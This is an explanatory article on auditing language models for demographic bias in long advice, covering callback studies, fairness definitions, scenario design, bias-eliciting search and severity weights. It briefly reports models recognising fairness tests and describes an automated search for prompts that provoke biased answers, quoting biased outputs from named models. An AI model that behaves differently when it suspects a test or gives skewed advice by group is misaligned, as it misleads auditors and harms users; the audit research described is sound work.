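# Measuring demographic bias in long, open-ended AI advice on hiring, mental health and other high-stakes matters

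## What is measured and where the method comes from

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers requests for advice in free text, often several paragraphs long. The advice may change with the person's apparent demographic group, such as their gender, race or age. Researchers test for this with audits, in which they send a model the same request many times, change only the signs of who is asking, and compare the answers. Social scientists originally developed this method to detect discrimination by employers and landlords, who mostly answer yes or no. Much of the difficulty in auditing AI advice comes from applying the method to page-long answers.

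Suppose two equally experienced users are offered the same marketing manager job at the same salary, and each asks a chatbot how to negotiate. One signs the message Emily, the other Greg. Emily's answer opens with flexible hours and parental leave and recommends a friendly tone, while Greg's opens with a salary figure and company shares. These answers are invented, but *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports a real experiment of this kind. Across two studies and four leading models, the advice gave more weight to flexibility and caregiving for women, and to pay and advancement for equally qualified men.

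The job offer and the question make up the scenario, which is all of the model's input except signs of the person's group. The signature is the demographic cue. A stated identity, a dialect or a detail from an earlier conversation can also be a cue. A prompt is the text a user sends, and two prompts that are identical except for the cue form a counterfactual pair. The answer to Greg's prompt shows what advice Emily would have received had she seemed to be a man. Chatbots choose words partly at random, so the same prompt gets a somewhat different answer each time. Auditors therefore resample, sending each prompt repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

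Emily and Greg are asking on their own behalf. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of how ChatGPT responds to user names, calls fairness toward the user first-person fairness. If a hiring manager instead describes Emily's counter-offer and asks how to respond, this is a question of third-person fairness, because the person who stands to lose is someone the user asks about. A model may treat Emily well as a user but badly as a candidate, so auditors have to test the two kinds of fairness separately.

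### Field experiments with names

Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, describes the audit study as a field experiment used mainly to test for discrimination where people would give the socially acceptable answer in surveys and interviews. Few employers, for example, will tell an interviewer that they prefer White applicants. Employment statistics don't settle the matter either, because any gap in hiring might reflect things about applicants that employers see and researchers do not.

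Some audits sent matched pairs of people, one White and one from a minority, to apply for the same job in person. Critics objected that coaching cannot make two people alike. The auditors also knew the purpose of the study and might have unintentionally behaved in ways that produced the expected result. Written applications avoid both problems because no one applies in person.

Audits of language models still cite *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) as the origin of their method. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Most advertisements got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other a Black-sounding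 name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not associate with the race the records predicted.

Résumés with White-sounding names, such as Emily, received callbacks 9.65% of the time, or about one in 10, while those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha, received them 6.45% of the time, or about one in 15. The gap was as large as the effect of about eight more years of work experience. Because names were assigned to résumés at random, qualifications could not differ systematically between the groups, so the name must have caused the difference.

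Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge several limits of the design. A callback is a crude outcome because it doesn't measure whether an applicant gets the job or what it pays. Some employers may not notice a name or may not infer race from it. A distinctive name could suggest social class as well as race, although they found little relationship between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who gave their children each name.

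Later studies are much larger, and they show that an overall average can hide gender bias. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports on more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Black-sounding names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women fared about equally on average, but some companies favored men and others favored women. Park and Oh (2025) pooled 37 American studies with 243,202 applications and also found no significant gender discrimination overall, but a bias that varied with the mix of men and women in the occupation. An audit of AI advice that averages over many jobs could also miss a gender gap if the model steers women toward one kind of offer in nursing and men toward the same kind in engineering.

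Research on language models has "imported the same logic", as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) puts it, and can apply it more strictly. An employer who received one résumé twice under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and rely on the random draw to even them out. A model that handles each request in a fresh session retains nothing from the last one. An auditor can send it exactly the same text as Emily and as Greg, a thousand times each. (In the 2004 experiment Emily and Greg were both White-sounding names, and the contrast was with Lakisha and Jamal. Here the contrast between them is gender, with perceived race roughly fixed.)

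### Why a long answer is harder to test than a yes or no

A callback study ends in two percentages, which makes its results easy to compare with those of any other. Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026), in *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, pooled 2,928 results from hiring and rental-housing experiments by means of a single number, the positive response ratio:

positive response ratio = (share of positive replies to the disadvantaged group) ÷ (share of positive replies to the comparison group)

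In the 2004 experiment, résumés with Black-sounding names had a callback rate of 6.45%, compared with 9.65% for those with white-sounding names. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.67, where 1 would mean equal treatment. To calculate a similar ratio for two pages of negotiation advice, researchers first have to decide what to count.

Two answers can differ by chance even when the name has no effect. Suppose a model mentions company shares in half of its answers, whatever the name. If an auditor collects one answer for Emily and one for Greg, the probability that only Greg's answer mentions shares is ½ × ½ = ¼, and the probability that only Emily's does is the same, so half of all such pairs will differ. A single striking pair, such as one shared as a screenshot, is therefore very weak evidence of bias. Evidence of bias requires a directional difference, one that consistently favors the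 same group over many pairs.

The differences also take several forms. Emily's answer may contradict a salary figure in Greg's, or leave it out. Both answers may list the same eight items in a different order, which changes what each user raises first. Or the items may match but the tone may differ, so that Greg reads "ask for" where Emily reads "you could see whether they might consider". Born and colleagues collected 6,000 answers in the open-ended part of their work and found that standard items such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for women and men. The gap was in the less standard items. For example, 80% of all mentions of childcare support appeared in advice to women. Suggesting childcare support is unobjectionable in any single answer, so the pattern is visible only when many answers are compared.

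Open-ended advice also often has no agreed correct answer. An evaluator can mark a mathematics response right or wrong, but competent advisers disagree about how hard to push in a negotiation, and at least as much about mental health. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 free-text answers from 41 models on 19 mental-health cases and deliberately defined no correct response, because experts differ on which treatments suit a given case. (They varied whether a clinician, a relative or the patient was asking, and did not compare demographic groups.) With a counterfactual pair, an auditor can check whether Emily and Greg received the same advice without knowing what the best advice is. However, the comparison alone cannot show who received the better advice, since Greg might lose the offer by asking for the ambitious salary suggested to him.

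Researchers can avoid these difficulties by asking for short answers. Born and colleagues did so in their second study, where models ranked a fixed list of 25 employment terms, and they acknowledge that the list gave them control but constrained the advice. Short answers can also be a poor guide to long ones. Flathers and colleagues found that models recommended in prose some treatments that the same models scored below zero on a rating scale.

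### Advice, decisions and stakes

Advice is guidance on what a particular person should do. "What salary should I ask for?" is a request for advice, while "What do marketing managers in Chicago earn?" is a request for information. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) makes roughly the same distinction in classifying about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of them. Of those conversations, 27% concerned health and wellness and 26% careers.

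The stakes of advice depend on how much harm a wrong answer can do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) grades them by how consequential the recommended action is, how hard it is to reverse and how much time it takes. A salary negotiation meets at least the first two criteria, because a candidate usually gets one chance at it and later percentage raises build on the starting figure. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) treats medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries as high-stakes uses. The stakes also depend on whether the user can get advice elsewhere. Some people told Claude that they had turned to it because they could not reach or afford a professional, so they have nobody to catch a skewed answer.

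People act on the advice AI models give them. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of 2,302 UK residents, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. The share stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. These figures are self-reported, and 59.5% of a control group who had chatted about hobbies also said they had followed advice, so part of the 75.6% may reflect a general tendency to say yes.

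Unlike advice, an automated decision directly changes a person's situation, as when a screening system rejects an application. It also comes from a short list of possible outputs. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, audited decisions of this type by giving five models job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases under names that signaled race and gender. They asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four people. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

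That result does not show that a model is unbiased as a negotiation coach. Advice changes what a person asks for. If Emily never asks for company shares, no record will show that she was refused them. Born and colleagues add that an employer usually has the data to compare the terms it offers women and men, whereas a candidate cannot see what an otherwise identical counterpart was told. However, Emily can ignore the chatbot, and different advice harms her only if it changes what she does. Born and colleagues measured the advice but not what people did afterward. The hiring manager's question about Emily falls between advice and decision because a human still decides, but the decision affects someone who never sees the conversation.

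### The steps of an audit

An audit of long answers passes through seven steps, and a mistake at any of them can produce a false verdict.

1. Define: the auditor states in advance which differences would count as bias, because two large sets of long answers always differ in something and a definition written afterwards can fit whatever turned up.
2. Write: the scenario should read like a real request, since a model may answer more carefully when it recognizes a test, and the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, asked what openly matched comparisons were for, called them fairness or bias tests 89% of the time.
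3. Cue: the auditor adds a name or another sign of the group, and may mistake the effect of that one sign for the effect of the group, although *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work on 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed answers in only partly overlapping ways.
4. Control: a paraphrase control, which rewords the prompt but keeps its meaning and the cue, shows how far any small edit moves the answer, provided that both groups get the same material (Vohra and Ravikiran saw an apparent racial gap of 0.32 shrink to 0.01 once they compared names on the same applications).
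5. Score: human raters, counting rules or a model judge (a language model that rates or compares answers) turn the text into numbers, and a score that counts only topics will miss an answer that tells Emily to apologize for asking.
6. Test: the auditor checks whether the difference exceeds what resampling produces by chance, and anyone who tests 25 employment terms separately at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm even from a model that treats everyone alike.
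7. Interpret: the last question is construct validity, the degree to which the score measures what the auditor takes it to measure, and the easiest error is to read one set of prompts as a verdict on AI advice in general, when Born and colleagues found lower salary recommendations for women than for men and Kearney and colleagues found higher ones.

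## Which differences in advice count as bias

The AI's answer to Emily opens with flexible hours, and its answer to Greg opens with a salary figure. Whether this difference counts as bias depends on the auditor's standard. Researchers use several standards, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two answers.

### Formal definitions

The reasoning behind counterfactual pairs comes from work on automated decisions such as lending and insurance. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group:

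P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here a is the person's actual group, a′ is any other group, and x is everything else known about the person. Ŷ(a′) is the decision the system would make if the person's group were a′. The two sides must be equal for every possible decision y.

Under this definition, changing a person's group also changes whatever membership in that group causes. Suppose that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges people of that race, even though it never looks at race. Kusner and colleagues count this as unfair, because the same driver, had they been of another race, might have bought a blue car and paid less. To judge such cases, researchers need a causal model, which is a set of explicit assumptions about which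 traits cause which. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world.

If Emily had been a man, she might have held different jobs and earned more in them. An auditor who changes only the signature leaves her work history unchanged, and so measures the effect of the name in the prompt rather than the effect of having lived as a man. This is a narrower question, but answering it requires no causal model. The definition has two further weaknesses for free text. It compares the probability of each exact output, and a page-long answer almost never appears twice word for word. It also ignores quality, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same bad advice would satisfy it.

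Counterfactual invariance replaces the exact match with a measured difference. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, write it as:

E[t(M(x′), M(x″))] ≤ ε

M(x′) and M(x″) are the model's answers to the two prompts of a counterfactual pair, t measures how much two answers differ, E is the average over many pairs, and ε is the largest average difference the auditor will tolerate. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) proposes several measures, including some based on word overlap, and advises masking words such as "he" and "she" before comparing answers. But word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. For example, "ask for $95,000" and "ask for $85,000" share nearly all their words but differ by $10,000.

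A second problem is that chance alone can make half of all pairs differ, as in the earlier example of company shares. A t that counts such pairs would then average ½ even when the name has no effect.

Xu and colleagues therefore propose group counterfactual fairness, which compares two sets of answers:

E[T(M(X | G′), M(X | G″))] ≤ ε

M(X | G′) is a set of answers to question X when the prompts signal group G′, and T measures the difference between the two sets. The FiSCo method tests whether answers to different groups are less alike than answers within one group. In the example above, two answers to Greg also disagree about shares half the time, so there is no gap. Now suppose the model mentions shares in 90% of answers to Greg and 10% of answers to Emily. An answer to Greg and an answer to Emily will disagree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, but two answers to Greg will disagree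 only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The gap shows that the name affects the answers. It would be just as large if the two percentages were swapped, so it does not show whom the difference favors or whether it does harm.

An auditor also has to decide which features of an answer to compare. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) require the two prompts to produce about the same mix of conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone, but allow names and pronouns to differ. They concede that no general formula extracts those features from free text.

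### Competing standards and kinds of harm

The strictest standard is that advice should not differ between demographic groups at all. Applying it doesn't require deciding what good advice is, but it counts every reliable difference as bias, including differences that favor no group overall. Kearney and colleagues measure sensitivity and bias separately. Their sensitivity score is the share of questions on which a model answers two groups differently. For Llama 3, it was just under 50% when they compared Black and White users asking for medical advice. Their bias score measures whether the differences go in the same direction across all the questions.

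A looser standard requires only equal quality. Eloundou and colleagues rated ChatGPT's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone, and found no significant differences by gender or race. *Dr. Bias* (2025) found a gap in readability. Mental-health advice for American Indian and Alaska Native patients scored as low as −8.7 on the Flesch scale, where plain English scores about 60 to 70. The Flesch formula measures only word and sentence length, so the low score suggests that the advice was harder to read but doesn't show that patients understood less of it.

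Answers with the same content can also differ in warmth. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compared the emotional tone of answers to users of different ages, genders and immigration backgrounds. Answers to older immigrant women scored 0.20 lower than answers to younger immigrant men. This is weak evidence, given 30 prompts per group, several comparisons and a p-value of 0.047, but it illustrates a harm that fact-checking would miss.

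Two answers of equal quality can still steer people toward different outcomes. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck et al., 2025) gives an example from its CAB benchmark, in which a co-founder asks for an email proposing how to divide a company among three founders. Each of Grok-4's emails would look professional on its own, but it proposed a 40% stake and final say on key matters for a male founder, and an equal 33% stake and a role centered on team building and collaboration for a female founder.

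A third standard, no harmful stereotypes, targets this kind of steering. For each prompt, Eloundou and colleagues calculate:

h = h_F − h_R

h_F is the share of answer pairs that fit a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. h_R is the share in which the same two kinds of answer go to the opposite people. Subtracting it removes apparent stereotypes that arise by chance. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% over random English prompts, though it exceeded 2% for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, when users asked for a story. An auditor who relied on this measure alone would miss an answer that was simply worse for one group without fitting any stereotype.

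### Exhibiting bias, mentioning it and refusing

A model exhibits bias if it advises Emily to ask for a lower salary than Greg. If it gives both the same figure but adds, for Emily, that women are often offered less and should check the pay range, it is mentioning bias. Staab and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks often confuse the two, and they score mentions of bias separately so that a model is not penalized for discussing a stereotype it does not follow.

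Researchers disagree about whether mentioning bias is harmless. Demir and colleagues lower the score of any answer that comments on the user's group when the request did not call for it. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, fault medical answers for leaving out social causes, such as attributing a group's higher cancer mortality to late diagnosis without mentioning unequal access to care. The two positions are compatible if what an answer should mention depends on what the user asked. Someone asking why a disparity exists needs to know the social causes, while someone asking how to save for retirement may not want a paragraph about race.

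Refusing to answer one group is a separate harm from giving it different advice, because a refusal leaves no advice to compare. Pfohl and colleagues give the example of a model that fully describes malaria symptoms for one group but declines to answer for another. Staab and colleagues record such refusals but halve their combined bias score when one occurs, because they are mainly interested in the answers models give. A model can therefore have a low combined score even if it refuses to answer some groups.

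### When equal treatment is wrong

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that treating groups the same, which the standards so far take to be the safe choice, can be a mistake. The American military draft applies only to men, so a chatbot that tells a young man and a young woman the same thing about their obligations misinforms one of them. Ignoring group membership can also hide past discrimination and so make present gaps between groups look innate. A model that ignored groups entirely could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed.

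*DART* (2026) gives a pair of examples from hiring. A Catholic diocese may favor Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, but a manager choosing a software engineer should not consider ethnicity. A model has to tell such cases apart, and Wang and colleagues measure this with 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. They use two scores:

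DiffAware = correct distinctions ÷ all questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where groups should be treated alike)

If a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of 1,000 questions that don't, its DiffAware score is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75. In tests from late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on either new measure. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their DiffAware scores. After that instruction, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it.

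Models can also make the opposite error of treating a difference as justified when it is not. In *DART*, Llama-3-8B classified different treatment as justified on 88.6% of prompts, although only 50.2% warranted it. A general instruction to notice groups cannot fix the problem, since Wang and colleagues found that such instructions could raise DiffAware but lower CtxtAware.

The main objection concerns who decides when a difference is justified. Wang and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which rest on values. One normative set is about whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black Americans in particular occupations, and anyone who opposes affirmative action will reject its answer key. Wang and colleagues accept this and suggest that users choose the sets whose values they share. Their questions also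 leave out medical reasons for different treatment and don't require free-text answers, so they support an argument about advice but don't measure advice itself.

### Personalized advice and guesses from a name

Good advisers adapt to the person they are advising, and a chatbot that ignored everything it knew about a user would give generic answers. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a case for demographic personalization in some contexts, because it could make answers more useful on average. They object that nobody can reliably infer a person's demographic attributes from a name.

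Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men care most about flexible hours, and everyone else cares most about pay. A chatbot that opens with flexibility for women and pay for men matches the priorities of 60% of users, compared with 50% if it opens the same way for everyone. That is a real gain, but it steers the 40% of women who care most about pay toward flexibility instead. The chatbot could avoid guessing by covering both topics or asking what matters most. Personalization is much easier to defend when it is based on what users have said about themselves, as when Emily or Greg mentions a newborn.

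### Three test cases

The table applies the four standards to three differences in advice: parental leave raised unprompted with Emily but not Greg, a culturally specific counseling service suggested to someone who has stated their background, and a pregnancy warning given to women who ask about valproate, a mood stabilizer that can cause birth defects.

| Standard | Parental leave | Counseling service | Pregnancy warning |
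|---|---|---|---|
| No difference at all | Bias | Bias | Bias |
| Equal quality | Not bias if the rest of the advice is as good | Not bias if the general help is as good | Not bias |
| No harmful stereotype | Bias if it recurs across many answers | Not bias unless it assumes a deficit | Not bias |
| Difference only where relevant | Bias | Depends on the request | Not bias |

Parental leave is the clearest case of an unjustified guess. Emily has not mentioned children, and Greg may want leave too. The model could treat them alike by raising leave with both or with neither. The question is harder if employers penalize women more than men for bargaining hard, because gentler wording might then serve Emily better. An auditor who allows relevant differences could accept gentler wording for her. Kusner and colleagues' approach weighs against it, since they argue that when a borrower's risk of default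 reflects an employer's prejudice, a fair lender should not pass that disadvantage on. However, Emily may lose the offer if the adviser doesn't warn her that she could be penalized. A reasonable compromise is to describe that risk, recommend the same salary figure as for Greg and let her choose the tone.

Whether mentioning the counseling service counts as bias depends largely on whether the answer adds it as an option or assumes the person needs it. Demir and colleagues expect answers to differ when a request concerns a resource that differs between groups, so someone who asks for a therapist familiar with their culture should get a specific suggestion. A stated background alone is a weaker reason for answers to differ. In one of Staab and colleagues' examples, a parent asked for a script for future meetings after a teacher had asked them to repeat themselves. Qwen3-235B's script had the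 White parent offer to rephrase or slow down and the Hispanic parent ask for an interpreter, although neither had mentioned difficulty with English.

Sex matters to the valproate question because an answer without the warning could endanger a woman who might become pregnant. That risk justifies the warning but no other difference between the answers. Demir and colleagues still mark down answers that give women more reassurance and men more technical detail. A supposed medical difference between groups can also be false. Pfohl and colleagues found that Google's Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, and only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts flagged the answer as biased.

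### Questions whose right answer does not depend on the group

Many auditors avoid these disputes by asking questions whose answers should not depend on the asker's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ask about symptoms for which the need for care does not depend on race or gender, and about legal problems in which the asker's group is irrelevant. Their salary questions state the job, company, location, education and experience, which they take to cover every legitimate influence on pay. Any difference between groups then counts as bias, whichever standard a reader prefers.

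Demir and colleagues labeled 1,737 of 2,582 counterfactual pairs as needing the same answer, 379 as needing different answers and 466 as acceptable either way. An audit restricted to pairs needing the same answer would drop a third of the total, including questions about health risks that vary by group and personal matters such as how to prepare for a blind date. It could not detect a model that fails to adapt when it should, or that adapts in the wrong way.

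Auditors also lack a good measure for the questions they drop. Pfohl and colleagues asked raters whether the ideal answers to two paired medical questions should differ. When raters said no, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed. When they said yes, the bias they reported had no clear relationship to how similar the answers were.

People also disagree about which questions should get different answers for different demographic groups. Health equity experts were more likely than physicians to say that ideal answers should differ, and Demir and colleagues call their own labels contestable. The restricted approach works well for "What salary should I ask for?" once the prompt describes the job and the candidate. It works less well for "How should I negotiate?" because a competent adviser might think that the risks of pushing hard differ for Emily and Greg.

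## Writing scenarios that resemble real requests for advice

Once auditors have decided which differences count as bias, they need to choose which requests to send to the model. The rate of bias they measure depends on that choice. A model might treat Emily and Greg alike when they ask what marketing managers earn, but differently when they ask how to answer a low salary offer, so testing only one of these questions reveals little about the other.

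### Where scenarios come from

Logged conversations are the most direct record of what people ask. Eloundou and colleagues found a net rate of harmful gender stereotypes below 0.1% in ChatGPT's responses to random English requests, whether or not the requests were for advice. Anthropic found that only about 6% of conversations with Claude sought personal guidance. If a chatbot stereotyped users in 1% of such conversations and in no others, the rate over all conversations would be 0.06 × 1% = 0.06%. An auditor interested in advice therefore has to pick out the advice requests before calculating a rate. Usually only the company that runs the chatbot can do this, because nobody else has the logs. Real messages also tend to reveal who wrote them, so changing the name may not produce a usable counterfactual pair. If Emily mentions her pregnancy, for example, the same message signed by Greg would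 be strange.

Templates avoid that problem. The auditor writes a request with gaps for the name and other details, and people check that every version makes sense. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko used 42 templates in a 2024 audit of advice about named people, according to SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026), a blog article on AI money advice. Such an audit measures bias on the templates it uses, and the average depends on how many of each kind the auditor included. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) built profiles from a list of ages, education levels and types of employment, using each equally often. In its main gender experiment, a sixth of the profiles had a PhD and there were as many 70-year-olds as 25-year-olds, so an average over them does not represent Indians, or Indians who ask chatbots about money.

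Auditors can also ask people to write the requests. The economists Taha Choukhmane and Tim de Silva and two colleagues recruited 1,000 American adults online, SmarterArticles reports, and asked each to describe their finances and request advice on saving and investing. These requests show what a broad group of adults would ask if prompted, including some who would never consult a chatbot. Prompts adapted from a real tool, such as a university's career chatbot, come from people who chose to use it. In both cases men and women may ask different things, so a gap in the advice they receive could come from their questions. To isolate the model's effect, the auditor has to remove signs of the writer's gender and send each request under both a man's name and a woman's name.

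### Searching for questions that provoke bias

A fourth approach is to search for questions on which models behave badly. Staab and colleagues built CAB in this way, with separate searches for sex, race and religion on each of five target models. They used smaller models for the search and left them out of the final comparison. The search has five steps:

1. Generate: GPT-5-mini writes a question with a gap for the user's group, such as a request from a male or female account manager for help apologizing to a client after a service outage. The researchers supply some questions to start from (155 for sex, but only 16 for race and 10 for religion).
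2. Vary the attribute: a program fills the gap with each group in turn, and the target model answers every version three times.
3. Score: GPT-5-mini, now acting as a model judge, reads all the answers together and grades them.
4. Mutate and select: the program saves questions that score above a threshold. In the next round of 200 questions it gives more space to topics that scored well, while GPT-5-mini refines some questions, replaces others and tries new topics. The search runs for up to 20 rounds.
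5. Verify by hand: the researchers discard questions that are badly worded, repetitive or too narrow, or that openly ask for different treatment.

The score in the third step, which they call fitness, is:

fitness = B × (1 − R/5) × (1 − A/5) × (1 − F/2)

B is the strength of the bias, R is how relevant the person's group is to the question, and A is how openly the answers acknowledge the bias, each graded from 1 to 5. F is 1 if the model refuses to answer one group and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge gives B = 4 to the emails in which a male co-founder gets a larger stake than a female one, and gives R and A a 1. The fitness is 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.56, above the threshold of 1.4 for questions about sex. With B = 2, the fitness would be 1.28, and the program would not save the question.

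Because the grades start at 1, the formula cannot give more than 3.2, although Staab and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 5. For the same reason, answers with no bias can score 0.64. None of the nine models in the final comparison averaged above 1, which is closer to no bias than it would seem on a scale from 0 to 5.

Searching is a good way to find rare failures. If a model gave biased advice on one request in 1,000, a random sample of 200 requests would miss it 82% of the time. CAB's questions are also more lifelike than those in most earlier benchmarks. They average about 60 words and cover topics such as parenting plans and recommendation letters. Stating "I'm male" in a work question is less natural, and scores fell by about 40% when names replaced such statements.

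The same method overstates how often bias occurs, because it keeps only the questions that drew biased answers. The researchers tried 5,126 questions about sex and saved 266, or about 5%. For race they saved 223 of 11,521 (2%), and for religion 247 of 8,140 (3%). Even these percentages are too high for ordinary requests, since each round concentrated on topics that had already produced bias. More than 65% of the sex questions in the finished benchmark drew a biased answer from at least one of the nine models. If the models were biased independently of each other, a rate of only 11% per model would be enough to produce that result (1 − 0.89⁹ ≈ 0.65).

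Some questions also pass by luck. If a model mentions company shares in half of its answers, as in the earlier example, there is a 2 × (½)⁶ = 1/32 chance that all three answers to one sex mention shares and none of the three answers to the other do. Among 5,126 such questions, about 160 would show this split by chance. Staab and colleagues reduce the problem by collecting fresh answers from different models for the final comparison. That doesn't make the mix of topics representative, and the same caution applies to OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompt set.

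The mix of questions also depends on how the search scores them. Early versions produced many race questions that models refused to answer for some groups, until the researchers penalized refusals. They also banned food questions from the religion set because these were crowding out other questions. Developers can use such a set to find faults to fix, but measuring how often users encounter them requires a sample of ordinary requests.

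### Weighting scenarios by severity

How often bias occurs is only part of what matters, since a rare error in advice to someone in crisis can do more damage than a common one in a news summary. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, therefore weight nine uses of language models by the harm that bias could do:

- Severe, weight 3: medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment and mental health.
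- Moderate, weight 2: education, recommendations and translation.
- Mild, weight 1: news summaries and general-purpose chatbots.

They test eight models on 12 datasets covering these uses and combine the results into a score out of 100:

HALF = 100 × Σ(w × s) ÷ Σw

Here s is a model's fairness score on one dataset, from 0 to 1, and w is that dataset's weight. A model that scored 0.4 on a severe dataset with weight 3 and 0.8 on a mild one with weight 1 would get 100 × (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.8) ÷ 4 = 50, compared with an unweighted average of 60.

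The order of the tiers is fairly easy to defend. Mekky and colleagues ask whether the harm can be undone, whether the people affected are vulnerable and how quickly the harm follows. They also note that European Union law already treats recruitment systems as high-risk. But these criteria do not determine the 3:2:1 ratio of the weights. A lost job might be ten times as bad as a slanted summary, or a hundred times. The researchers acknowledge that the weights reflect value judgments and invite users to change them.

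Averaging the 12 published scores equally, without the weights, gives almost the same ranking of models, and only closely ranked models trade places. Mekky and colleagues report much larger changes, but the figures they print as unweighted averages match the models' scores on a single dataset, the multiple-choice benchmark BBQ. Heavier weights would change the ranking more. If severe uses counted six times as much as mild ones, o4-mini would overtake Claude 4 for first place. Because the weights apply to each dataset, mental health, with two datasets, counts twice as much as recruitment, with one.

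The severity of bias in a chatbot's advice should depend on what the person asks, not on which product they use. Mekky and colleagues call bias in general-purpose chatbots mild because, they argue, users understand the limits of these systems and don't treat their answers as authoritative. But in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, three-quarters of those who discussed personal matters with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. *HALF* would rate bias in a specialized mental-health chatbot as severe, but people also take mental-health problems to general-purpose chatbots.

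A high severity weight doesn't make a dataset a test of advice. In *HALF*, models label mental-health posts and accept or reject résumés, but they don't advise anyone. The choice of dataset can matter more than the weight, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one mental-health dataset and 0.65 on the other. An audit that uses severity weights should also report each result separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

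### How much to say about the person

A full prompt states every fact that should affect the answer, as Tonneau and colleagues' salary questions do. With it, an auditor tests whether a model discriminates between equals. A sparse prompt leaves facts out, and the auditor learns what the model assumes in their place. Suppose a model adds $2,000 to its salary suggestion for each year of experience, and guesses that Greg has eight years and Emily six. With a sparse prompt, Greg's figure will be $4,000 higher. Once both prompts state eight years, the gap disappears. Neither result is wrong, but they answer different questions. (Adding or removing facts is also different from rewording a finished scenario, which leaves the facts as they were.)

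Mahajan gave GPT-4o sparse descriptions of invented Indian users, with details such as gender, age, education and employment but not how much money they had, and collected 31,734 answers. The model wrote financial advice and estimated each user's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following it. In the main gender experiment, it estimated men's initial resources at 264,700 rupees on average and those of otherwise identical women at 165,400, a gap of 60.1%.

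The gap between the medians was much smaller, at 8% (27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women), so a minority of profiles with very large estimates must account for most of the difference in averages. These are probably the older profiles, since average initial wealth was about 699,000 rupees at age 70 and 14,000 at age 25. Giving 70-year-olds as much weight as 25-year-olds therefore strongly affects the headline figure.

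The estimates might reflect real inequality, since men in India tend to have more money than women. But the advice may be based on a guess that is wrong for the person asking. In one of Mahajan's examples, the advice to a man was to start investing monthly in a mutual fund, and the advice to a woman was to consider a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme. In the main gender experiment, riskier assets such as shares came up in 53% of answers to men and 49% of answers to women, a gap that could be due to chance.

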